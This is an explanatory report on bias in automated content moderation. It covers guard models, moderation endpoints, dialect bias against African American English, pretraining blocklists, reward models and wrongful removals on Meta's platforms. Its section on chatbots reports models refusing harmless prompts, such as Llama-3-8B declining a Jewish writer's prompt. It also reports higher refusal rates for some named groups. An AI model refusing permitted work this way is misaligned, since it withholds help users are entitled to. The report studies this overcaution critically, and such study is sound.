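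Chance and Chang's other results for this endpoint are doubtful. They describe it as returning scores, as do Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) in *Not Safe for All*, a study of filters for image generators. But Chance and Chang also report that it followed their prompts, chose a label and explained its choice, which a service that returns only scores cannot do. Those answers presumably came from a general-purpose model. GPT-4o is the obvious candidate, since its results are very similar to those reported for the endpoint. Until someone explains the discrepancy, only the category scores are safe to use as evidence about the endpoint.

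Nearly half of the posts (141) came from DynaHate, a research collection of texts that people wrote to fool a hate speech classifier. The flagging rates may therefore differ on ordinary posts. All the systems except Perspective are from the 2024 generation, so the audit cannot show how well the leading models of 2026 handle reclaimed slurs.

### Adding a rule about reclaimed slurs

If written rules are the main advantage of the newer systems, adding a rule about reclaimed language should help. Chance and Chang gave the general-purpose models a second prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use, and added a sentence to ShieldGemma's hate speech rule saying that reclaimed language is not a violation.

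ShieldGemma's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. F1 is easy to raise on this test by flagging less. About 59% of the posts are reclaimed, so a program that answered "reclaimed" every time would have an accuracy of 0.59, a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.59 \times 1}{0.59 + 1} \approx 0.74$$

That is higher than ShieldGemma's score with the extra rule, from a program that would let through every insult.

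The changes in P(yes) are more informative. The rule lowered P(yes) by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. A fall of 0.13 changes the verdict only for posts that had scored between 0.50 and 0.63.

| | Fall for reclaimed uses | Fall for derogatory uses |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| b-word | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| All three slurs | 0.13 | 0.06 |

For the n-word, the new rule had much the same effect as raising the threshold. For the b-word, it lowered scores for derogatory uses more than scores for reclaimed ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the rule made ShieldGemma more lenient without making it better at distinguishing the two uses. That conclusion fits these two slurs, but the overall averages suggest that the rule worked considerably better on the f-word, where scores for reclaimed uses must have fallen much further than scores for derogatory ones.

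Among the general-purpose models, the longer prompt raised F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 and lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Even with the definitions, only GPT-4o of the four had accuracy above 0.59. The setup that Chance and Chang list as OpenAI's endpoint also exceeded 0.59. Gemma 2 had labeled almost nothing as reclaimed in one of the two conditions, so part of its gain may come from using that label more often.

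The longer prompt also added an instruction to assume that the author was in-group, which brought the models' task closer to the annotators'. Some of the improvement may come from this instruction rather than the definitions, since two of the three language models in Dorn and colleagues' experiment wrongly flagged fewer posts when told that the author was in-group. Chance and Chang did not test the two changes separately.

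The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' stated reasons. Without definitions, the models mentioned emoji, playfulness or power between groups, but when the prompt included definitions, they repeated words from it, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion". "Reclamatory", which appears only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. An operator can tell from such an explanation which definition the model was given, but not whether the definition determined its decision.

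### Harmless stories that moderation services flag

Companies also place moderation services between a chatbot and its user, where a wrongful flag can stop somebody from getting a story about a disabled character. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five services for this kind of error: Perspective, Google's and OpenAI's moderation services, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt that the company supplies. They measured what they call speech suppression for each group i:

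$$\text{suppression}_i = \frac{FPR_i}{FPR}$$

If a service wrongly flags 4% of all harmless texts and 6% of harmless texts about disability, its ratio for disability is 1.5. This ratio lets readers compare strict services with lenient ones. It would also be 1.5 if the rates were 0.04% and 0.06%, so it does not show how common wrongful flags are.

Four of the seven datasets contain short texts such as online comments. The other three contain longer texts closer to what people ask chatbots to write, including plot summaries of films and television episodes. For the plots, Proebsting and colleagues used age ratings to avoid the cost of human labelling. If a film was rated suitable for 13-year-olds, they assumed a filter should pass its plot summary. They used Wikipedia categories and similar lists to decide which group a film was about.

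The services were more likely to wrongly flag texts about seven of the nine groups, all except Christians and straight people, than other texts. The affected groups included men and white people, so the bias is not only against minorities. The services did better on the longer texts than on the short ones.

Texts about disability tended to be flagged for self-harm or health, texts about non-Christian religions for hate or violence, and texts about sexual orientation, including heterosexuality, for sexual content. Early versions of Perspective had one toxicity score that an identity term could raise. In a service with a dozen categories, the same term can trigger a flag in any of them, so an operator who checks only the hate category will miss most of the possible flags.

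These comparisons have the same weakness as other tests on real texts. Stories about disabled people may mention self-harm more often, and a plot suitable for teenagers can still contain a murder that a rule against violence covers. Some of the extra flags may therefore be due to the events in a story. Measuring the effect of the group itself would require matched plots in which only the group changes.

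### Chatbots that refuse harmless prompts

A chatbot can also block text without a separate filter by refusing to answer. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured refusals by 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some of their prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of about 250,000 machine-written statements about 13 groups, roughly half harmless and half toxic. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.61% across all the groups. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused a prompt from a writer who was "proud to be Jewish", declining to produce anything discriminatory.

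ToxiGen's harmless statements differ between groups, so the gap between 16.32% and 8.61% does not isolate the effect of the word "Jewish". People have checked only a subset of its labels, and some statements labeled harmless may contain a stereotype. Many of the harmless statements contain no request, so a chatbot has to guess what the user wants.

The refusal rates themselves are more reliable. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models from different companies classify the answers, and Llama-3.1-8B's overall refusal rate was 8.61% with one and 8.71% with the other. The table also includes results from BOLD, a collection of harmless sentence openings from Wikipedia.

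| Model | Harmless ToxiGen prompts refused | BOLD prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.62% | 8.87% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.08% | 2.80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.61% | 0.53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.32% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.93% | 0.00% |

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal behavior is stable within a model family. In the Llama family, though, refusals on BOLD fell with every version, and refusals on ToxiGen fell by nearly 90% between Llama 3 and Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 is much larger than the other models, so size may explain part of the drop.

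Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones (−0.03). The two judges often disagreed about what counted as harmful compliance, so this correlation is less certain than the refusal rates.

The group named in a harmful request also affects whether models refuse it. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted the names of 41 groups into each of 800 templates for harmful requests, such as one for an essay arguing that members of a group should not hold important jobs. On average, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B refused requests about Mexicans, transgender people and Jews most often, and those about Americans, Canadians, the French and Taoists least often. Only GPT-4o's responses to requests about gender showed no significant difference.

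Because the requests differ only in the group named, this is better evidence that the name itself matters. The error here was complying with the requests about the other groups, so these refusals are not false positives. But if some names make refusal more likely for both harmful and harmless prompts, the effect resembles Perspective's early bias, in which the word "homosexual" raised the scores of both toxic and harmless sentences.

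### African American English

None of these tests would reveal a bias against AAE, because they vary the group a text names, not the dialect it is written in. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models associated African Americans with fairly positive traits when a prompt named their race, but with negative ones when only the dialect suggested it. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained with human feedback.

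One plausible explanation is that this training taught the models not to disparage groups by name but left their associations with dialect unchanged. If so, a moderator could do very well on HateCheck and still be harsher on posts in AAE. A rule to treat all races alike might not help either, since most posts in AAE do not mention race. However, Hofmann and colleagues studied what models associate with a speaker. A model can associate a writer's dialect with negative traits and still correctly judge that the post breaks no rule, so their results do not give a false positive rate.

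Kim and colleagues tested three text filters, including OpenAI's moderation endpoint, on requests to image generators. They had GPT-5.4 translate 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts from standard English into African American English (AAE) and four other varieties, then ran the filters on both versions.

| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged, standard English | Harmless prompts flagged, AAE | Harmful prompts caught, standard English | Harmful prompts caught, AAE |
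|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 15.6% | 32.4% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| LatentGuard | 3.8% | 8.1% | 37.3% | 52.4% |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.21% | 0.09% | 30.0% | 26.9% |

NSFW-T, a small trained classifier, behaved like the older toxicity classifiers. It scored a description of an unmade bed at 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in AAE. LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts, also flagged more prompts in AAE, both harmless and harmful. OpenAI's endpoint flagged hardly any harmless prompts in either variety and missed slightly more harmful ones in AAE.

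To check whether the filters were reacting just to unusual spelling, Kim and colleagues added typing errors to the standard English prompts until a language model's representation of them shifted as far as it had for the AAE versions. Typing errors lowered the share of harmful prompts that OpenAI's endpoint caught by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 3.1 points for AAE. Most of the small loss for AAE therefore seems to come from the dialect or from the way GPT-5.4 wrote it.

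The result for harmless prompts is encouraging but limited. The endpoint's rates correspond to only about five wrongful flags in standard English and two in AAE. The prompts, which describe scenes such as bedrooms and skateboarders, also contain little that could offend anyone, whereas swearing and the n-word accounted for many of the flags in the tweets that researchers used to study older classifiers. No AAE speaker checked the translations, and spellings such as "da window" may reflect how GPT-5.4 renders AAE more than how people write it.

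There is even less evidence about other current moderators. None of these audits measured how often Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or WildGuard wrongly flags posts in AAE. For systems from 2025 and 2026, Wang and Song's results and Hu's figures for gpt-5.4-mini cover group names and general harms, not dialect. Measuring dialect bias in these systems would require a set of posts written by AAE speakers and labelled by other AAE speakers, which Harris and colleagues found lacking in 2022. Collecting the posts would take much longer than running them through any guard model, which a researcher could do in an afternoon.

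## Filters that decide what language models learn from

A language model that moderates posts learns about dialects mostly from its training data, which developers choose using other filters. In pretraining, the first of two main stages, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents, mostly web pages. Later training adjusts it to give the kind of answers that people prefer. A biased filter can discard pages in African American English (AAE) from the pretraining data and give low scores to answers in AAE during later training.

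### The blocklist behind C4

Many pretraining datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers extract the text, drop pages in the wrong language, remove duplicates and fragments, and filter out what looks harmful or badly written. They process hundreds of millions of pages, too many for anyone to check what the filters discard.

Google researchers built one such collection, C4, from the archive's April 2019 snapshot. One of its filters was a blocklist that included "sex", "porn", the f-word and the n-word with a final "-a". The filter removed any page that contained a listed word, so it excluded a medical article that mentioned sex once. The list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting such words, a use in which a mistake does little harm.

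*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except the blocklist. The blocklist had cut the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million, removing 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, since long pages have more chances to contain a listed word.

They then ran Blodgett and colleagues' dialect detector on both versions and assigned each page to its most likely variety.

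| Variety of English | Pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

For pages that mention sexual minorities, Dodge and colleagues did not give removal rates. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which for a given identity term comes to

$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{removed} \mid \text{page mentions the term})}{P(\text{removed})}$$

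Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if the blocklist removes pages containing a term at the same rate as pages overall, and log 3 if it removes them at three times that rate. Terms for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", had higher PMI than terms for race or ethnicity.

Google's researchers intended some of these removals. When Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages, they judged only 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. In a separate analysis, a program sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. The largely sexual groups held 31% of the pages, and others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Nobody checked how many of the removed AAE pages were harmless, so the 42% is not a false positive rate.

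### How much AAE the collections contain

In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues ran the same detector on 12 open collections, including some that developers have used for more recent models.

| Collection | Pages classed as AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
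| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

(The figure for RedPajama-v2 is an estimate from a sample, with a margin of error of 0.09 points. The published page counts for that sample give 0.39%.)

The blocklist explains little of this scarcity, since AAE would make up only 0.11% of C4 without it. Deas and colleagues call AAE underrepresented compared with the US population, but the comparison is loose because many African Americans write web pages in standard English and much of the English-language web comes from other countries. Nobody knows what AAE's share would be without any filtering.

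The detector, which was trained on tweets, is also unreliable on web pages. Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics checked a sample from C4. They found features of AAE in 45% of the pages that the detector rated 50–60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the pages without AAE features were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The check did not cover pages rated below 50%, which by the published counts make up nearly four-fifths of C4's supposed AAE. The detector's errors also make the 42% removal rate less reliable, because lists of rap songs may well contain a blocked word.

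Even the pages with AAE features were often poor examples of the dialect. The annotators thought 51% of those left in C4 were unlikely to be by an AAE speaker, and most of these did not seem to have a human author. Others were advertising, such as a company inviting customers to "ball out" by clicking a link. About 12% of C4's AAE pages shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, though a run that short can match by chance.

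The annotators also judged 29% of the remaining AAE texts inappropriate for a chatbot to write. Some of these contained misspelled or asterisked swear words that the blocklist had missed. The share was higher without the blocklist, so the list did remove some inappropriate texts. But the annotators agreed only slightly about what was inappropriate, and a larger panel might give a different figure.

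### What newer filters do to AAE

Newer collections rely more on trained models than on word lists. Some score toxicity, and others score "quality", often by how closely a page resembles Wikipedia or another trusted source. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on pages from RedPajama-v2. They compared pages that the detector rated at least 80% likely to be AAE with an equal number of white-aligned pages. Thirteen filters gave the AAE pages lower average scores. One of these was Dolma's toxicity filter, which was trained on comments that Jigsaw released. It also flagged about 8% of the harmless queer slang that Veloso and colleagues collected.

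This result is weaker evidence of dialect bias than it looks. In C4, only about 30% of the pages rated at least 80% likely to be AAE had any AAE features. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the low scores went to lists of search terms, which a quality filter ought to reject. Average scores also don't show how many pages a filter would remove, because that depends on the filter's threshold.

A second test used texts from known sources: transcripts of spoken AAE, hip-hop lyrics and tweets that the detector had classed as AAE. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts higher than the lyrics and tweets. This suggests that the filters react more to slang and unusual spelling than to AAE grammar, much as Harris and colleagues found for toxicity classifiers. But the test had no matching transcripts in standard English, so it cannot show whether the filters put AAE speech at a disadvantage.

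Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared different kinds of filter on the same web pages. They took five samples, each of about 103,000 pages, from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot and found the sentences or pages that mentioned people listed in Wikidata, a public database. The table shows the share of these mentions that each filter removed. "Postcolonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

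| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

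The blocklist and Dolma's classifier removed a larger share of the mentions of women than of men. Part of this gap was intended, since the Western women they removed most often were pornographic actors, who were not among the most often mentioned. The study did not measure dialect, but it found that quality filters discard far more text than toxicity filters do, so quality filters are the more likely cause if AAE is disappearing from newer collections.

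Quality filters are also a poor substitute for toxicity filters. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all the sentences but about 90% of those that a blocklist or toxicity classifier had flagged as harmful.

All of this evidence comes from collections that anyone can inspect. Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on language models and found that the more recent ones disclose less about filtering. They found no mention in the Claude and DeepSeek-V3 reports of filtering pretraining data for harm, so outsiders cannot tell what the developers removed, if anything.

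### Reward models

In the later stage of training, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair, one answer is marked as better, usually by a paid worker. A reward model learns from these pairs to score any answer. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model gives low scores to answers in AAE, the chatbot will learn to avoid AAE, even if no developer wanted that.

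Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs. Researchers can still calculate the score that this training implies for an answer y to a prompt x:

$$\text{score}(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, and π_ref is the probability before this training. An answer has a positive score if training made it more likely.

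Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 open models of both kinds. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a program to translate everything into AAE. Ten of its rules changed grammar, and ten more changed spelling to reflect pronunciation. A model was counted as correct if it gave the better answer the higher score.

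All 17 models were less accurate in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The drop averaged 4 percentage points, from about 78% to 74%, where guessing would give 50%. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, the model scored a refusal higher in standard English but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher in AAE.

The translations may account for some of the drop. AAE speakers had rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural, so a reward model might be reacting to unnatural text rather than to AAE. A comparison with misspelled standard English, like the one Kim and colleagues used for image-generator filters, would help separate the two explanations.

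Results on human-written text give some reason for this doubt. When Mire and colleagues compared scores for the same answer in the two varieties, all 17 models scored the standard English version higher than the machine-translated AAE version. When they repeated the comparison with 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly AAE tweets with standard English equivalents, nine models scored the AAE versions higher, six scored the standard English versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts and were unlike chatbot answers, which may also have affected the scores.

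The last experiment tested which variety the models favour in a reply. Even when the prompt was in AAE, all 17 scored a standard English reply higher than the same reply in AAE, by between 0.34 and 0.85 standard deviations. Training a chatbot on such scores should steer it towards standard English, but Mire and colleagues did not train one to test this. This experiment also used the machine translations.

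It is also unclear whether AAE speakers would object to this steering. Finch and colleagues (2025) found that AAE speakers rated a chatbot writing in AAE as less trustworthy than one writing in standard English. Misjudging which answer is better is a more obvious fault, because it could give users who write in AAE worse or less safe answers.

Developers also use detoxification methods to make a finished model's output less toxic. Mire and colleagues describe these methods as often brittle, so a model may write acceptable text for one kind of prompt but not for another.

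### Whether the bias feeds on itself

These biases could reinforce each other. If filters remove AAE from the training text, the model learns less about the dialect and may wrongly flag more AAE posts when a company uses it as a moderator. If developers also use the model to select training text for its successor, that text may contain even less AAE.

Developers already use language models to select training text. The filter used to build FineWeb-Edu was trained on Llama 3's ratings of how educational web pages were, and the resulting dataset had the lowest share of AAE in Deas and colleagues' table. Much of the reason is that selecting for educational pages would exclude most informal writing in any dialect.

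The evidence for the earlier steps is incomplete. Dodge and colleagues state that models will perform poorly on text from the groups whose pages a blocklist removes, and *Dialect vs Demographics* treats poor handling of AAE as a direct result of filtering, but neither tests the claim. Veloso and colleagues came closer by measuring how well small language models trained on 25 different collections predicted sentences containing queer slang. The results varied with the training collection, and all the models did worse on slang from African American and Latino communities. This supports the claim that training text affects how well a model handles a community's language, but these models were not acting as moderators.

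According to Stranisci and Hardmeier's summary, Longpre and colleagues (2024) found that removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at classifying toxicity. This links filtering to moderation, but not to errors on a particular dialect. None of these studies tests whether leaving AAE out of pretraining data affects a moderation system's false positive rate.

A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with more AAE in its data, and have both moderate the same harmless posts. The two versions of C4 are available for this, but the difference in their AAE shares (0.07% and 0.11%) may be too small to have a measurable effect. Adding text by known AAE speakers to one version would make a better test.

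The effect may not be large. Even 0.12% of Dolma is about 3 million pages, which may be enough to learn from if a fair share of them really are in AAE. Adding text about a group can also add abuse of it. In Veloso and colleagues' experiment, the models that predicted queer slang best tended to show more bias against queer people on a separate test, although the correlation was weak and could be due to chance. A model that understands AAE well can also still flag it if the people who labelled its moderation examples mistook the dialect for rudeness.

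## What wrongful flags do to people on platforms

In September 2025 a Brazilian Instagram user posted nine images honouring older generations of lesbians, whom she called "grandmothers". Instagram's owner, Meta, removed one of the images as hateful conduct. That image contained no slur, and its text described how people speak of "very close friendships" between women who in fact lived together as couples for decades. Two of the other images contained "sapatão", a Brazilian slur that the user said lesbians like her use to reclaim it.

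The author appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, and Meta restored the image after the Board raised the case. The Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (28 April 2026) blames the removal on Meta's "repeated errors" with its exception for reclaimed slurs and with posts made up of several images.

### What caused the removal

A removal can result from a classifier's score, a written rule, a reviewer's decision, a complaint from another user, or several of these together. In this case, the error was in how the written rule was applied, not in the rule itself. Meta bans slurs but allows people to use them "self-referentially or in an empowering way" if their intention is clear. Meta admits the error in *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) but doesn't say whether software or a person made it, and the Board's decision doesn't establish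 this either.

The removal has several possible explanations. A classifier may have reacted to the subject of the image, much as Perspective's first version gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing "lesbian". Or it may have detected the slur elsewhere in the post and penalised the wrong image. A human reviewer could have made the same mistake. In an earlier case, about a poem on a political protest in Argentina, the Oversight Board found that moderators had missed the context because their software did not show them the whole series of images. A similar problem here would explain why a reviewer overlooked the post's friendly tone, but not why anyone found a slur in an image that had none. Another user may have reported the post, which would explain why Meta reviewed it but not why Meta removed it.

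Most people whose posts are removed know even less than this. In *(In)visible moderation*, Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) studied moderation on the streaming site Twitch and the discussion site Reddit, and they note that bias is hard to assess because the removal process is hidden. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) points out that platforms also rarely disclose who their moderators are, or how much weight they give to moderators, paid raters and users.

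Users come up with their own explanations for flags, which Mayworm and colleagues call folk theories. In an opinion piece that the radio station Kiss Richmond published in May 2026, a writer blamed action against a post on "a faulty algorithm easily duped by a committed group of online trolls". This theory combines two causes, mass reporting and bad software. It may be right, but users seldom see the evidence that would confirm it. The platform could check its records of who reported the post and how its classifier scored it.

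### From one removal to a lost account

A wrongful removal can count against the author later. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) explains that many violations on Meta's platforms earn the account a strike, which expires after a year. The first strike usually brings only a warning. On Facebook, further strikes lead to longer and longer suspensions and eventually to a permanent ban. Instagram has no temporary suspensions. It stops an account from livestreaming, which only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can do anyway, and the next step the Board describes is a permanent ban. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reports another penalty, removal from recommendations, which leaves posts up but means fewer strangers see them. Instagram users often call this a "shadowban".

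Because strikes accumulate, a moderate difference in wrongful removals can lead to a very large difference in penalties. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, less than 1% of what people posted, and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been errors. On those figures, Meta wrongly removed at most about 0.2% of all content.

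Suppose that someone posts or comments 500 times a year without breaking any rule. At a rate of 0.2%, they can expect one wrongful removal. Suppose that a second person writes in a way that triples the rate, so that they can expect three. If mistakes occur at random and each one earns a strike, the probability of at least five strikes in a year is

$$P(\text{at least } 5) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{4} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{i}}{i!}$$

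where λ is the expected number of mistakes. This gives 0.4% for the first person and 18% for the second. The second person is three times as likely to lose any given post but about fifty times as likely to reach five strikes.

The tripled rate is invented, and Meta does not issue a strike for every removal, so the real figures will differ. Real mistakes are also not random. Someone who greets friends with the same reclaimed slur every day will be wrongly flagged again and again, while most users never encounter that error. Five strikes is a realistic but uncertain threshold. According to the Oversight Board, one Meta help page says that users may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes, and another says after ten.

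Appeals are supposed to stop mistakes from accumulating. When the Board asked for comments on account bans, it received more than 750 that met its terms. Many wrote that they had been unable to appeal, had never received an explanation or could not download what they had posted. Some had opened a new account to pay for Meta's premium support but got no useful help. Others reported that Meta had banned the new account too, because its rules forbid people from returning after a ban. Commenters described lost friendships, customers and income, and damage to their mental health.

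These comments are good evidence of how a ban can affect someone, but poor evidence about toxicity classifiers. Many of the commenters said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material, which different systems detect, and some blamed their bans on strangers who had taken over their accounts. People with a grievance were also far more likely to write in than people whose appeals had succeeded.

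### Who reports losing posts

In the magazine Salty, Haimson listed long-standing complaints: transgender people said TikTok censored their videos, Black users said Facebook stopped them from discussing racism, and conservatives said social media censored them in general. For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed social media users about the posts and accounts they had lost, to find out whether such complaints held up on a larger scale. They analysed the answers statistically and sorted participants' descriptions of what platforms had removed.

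Conservative, transgender and Black participants all reported more removals than other users did, but the kinds of posts removed differed. Conservatives' removed posts were often offensive, hateful or misleading, or about Covid-19, and many seem to have broken the platforms' rules. Transgender participants often reported removals of posts that followed the rules but that platforms treated as sexual, posts about transgender or queer life, and posts criticising a dominant group such as men. Black participants most often reported removals of posts about racism and racial justice.

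A higher rate of removals for one group can have different causes. According to Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*, a study in *Nature* followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 American election. Twitter suspended pro-Trump users far more often than pro-Biden users, but the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news, so a neutral rule against misinformation would have produced much the same gap.

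The descriptions of removed posts in Haimson and colleagues' survey suggest that this explanation works less well for Black and transgender users. They can't rule it out, because users were describing their own posts and may remember them kindly or misunderstand the rule. The survey also doesn't separate removals by text filters from other removals. When a platform takes down a transgender man's photograph as adult content, for example, the likely cause is a nudity rule or an image classifier. A group that posts more will also lose more posts at the same error rate. The survey does show what the removed posts were about, and for Black users the subject was often racism.

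### Reports of racism that neighbours and software both flag

Lee (2023), in *Won't you be my neighbor?*, had access to millions of posts from a social media platform for neighbours. Lee compared posts disclosing racial discrimination in the neighbourhood with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race. This is a better comparison than one with ordinary posts, since complaints about neighbours are likely to sound angrier. Moderation algorithms and users both flagged the disclosures of racism more often.

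A later journal article from the same line of research tested five widely used moderation algorithms, including some recent language models, on actual posts from such a platform. All five disproportionately flagged posts by people describing racism they had experienced. One likely reason is that people describing a racist encounter have to name a group and may quote the other person, and classifiers often misjudge both.

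The human flags need another explanation, because a neighbour who reads the whole post can presumably tell a victim from an attacker. Some readers may take an accusation of racism as an attack on the neighbourhood, or think the subject doesn't belong on the platform. Some flags may also be fair, since a post can describe real discrimination and still break a rule against shaming a named person.

In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw such a post suppressed came to think worse of the community and of their own place in it. A filter's mistakes can therefore affect people who never had a post removed. Feeling unwelcome could plausibly lead people to post less, but the finding is about their view of the community, so it is only indirect evidence of self-censorship.

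Presenting the community's guidelines differently also made both liberals and conservatives less likely to silence disclosures. Instructions had a similar effect in the experiment that told crowdworkers about a tweet's dialect. Changing the guidelines' presentation is an easy fix for a platform, provided that people still report real abuse as often as before.

### Facebook's race-blind rules

Sometimes the written policy is at fault, and even a classifier that applied it perfectly would repeat the fault. For years Facebook's hate speech rules protected characteristics such as race and sex, whichever race or sex a post attacked. Internal training material published by ProPublica in 2017 showed that the rules protected "white men" but not "black children". Race and sex were protected characteristics but age was not, and adding an unprotected characteristic cancelled the protection.

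The rules also treat contempt for white people the same as contempt for Black people. A Black user who wrote in anger about white people after a racist incident could therefore lose the post, and the reviewer who removed it would have applied the rules correctly. Anyone who counts that removal as a false positive is disagreeing with the policy rather than with how it was applied. Such removals probably account for some of the posts about racism or dominant groups that Haimson and colleagues' participants reported losing.

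In July 2020 NBC News, citing current and former employees, reported that Facebook researchers had in 2019 studied proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts. Under those rules, American users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than users whose activity suggested they were white. The figure describes a proposal, depends on guesses about users' race, and doesn't separate wrongful bans from deserved ones. But the researchers could observe what happened to whole accounts instead of relying on what users remembered.

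The Washington Post reported in December 2020 that Facebook had begun to abandon the race-blind approach in its automated systems. Engineers ranked attacks by likely harm, so that the software would prioritize "Gay people are disgusting" over "Men are pigs". The project focused on slurs against Black people, Muslims, Jews, people of more than one race and LGBTQ people. The software stopped automatically deleting contemptuous remarks about white people, men and Americans, though these remarks were still against the rules and users could still report them. According to internal documents, this meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day.

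That number measures how much the software's behaviour changed, not how many mistakes Facebook corrected. Some of the 10,000 posts were no doubt jokes or complaints about racism, and others were plain contempt aimed at a lower-priority target. Facebook changed the priorities but kept its race-blind rule, so the change did not settle whether such a rule is right in principle.

### Meta's attempt to make fewer mistakes

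In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, changed course again, saying it wanted to make fewer mistakes. It said it would focus automated detection on the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and would generally wait for someone to report lesser ones. In a later statement quoted by the Oversight Board, Meta listed hateful conduct among the violations for which it now relies more on user reports. Meta also narrowed the policy itself, and now allows users to call gay or transgender people mentally ill, for example.

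Using automated detection less should reduce the number of posts that a classifier wrongly flags, but it also gives more influence to users who report posts. If Facebook's users resemble the neighbours in Lee's research, they will report disclosures of racism more often than other complaints, and reviewers or classifiers will then be judging posts selected by a biased sample of readers. An organised group can also skew this selection on purpose.

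Wrongful removals of reclaimed slurs continued after the change. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (June 2026) dealt with five posts from April to November 2025. Meta had removed all five, then restored them when the Board took up the cases.

| Country | What the post contained | Why Meta restored it |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | A drag queen describing their own walk and clothes with a Greek equivalent of the f-word | The speaker meant themselves |
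| Germany | A man or woman in Berlin calling themselves a "Turkish-speaking" f-word, in Turkish | The speaker meant themselves |
| Ecuador | A comment greeting a friend as "my cholo", a word long used to demean Indigenous and mestizo people | The word is often affectionate in Ecuador |
| United States | A rap battle in which a white rapper repeated a Black rapper's lines with "cracker" in place of the n-word | Both rappers used the words about themselves |
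| India | A history of the revolutionary Udaiya Chamar, whose name includes a caste term that is also a slur | The caption showed that the video was about Dalit history |

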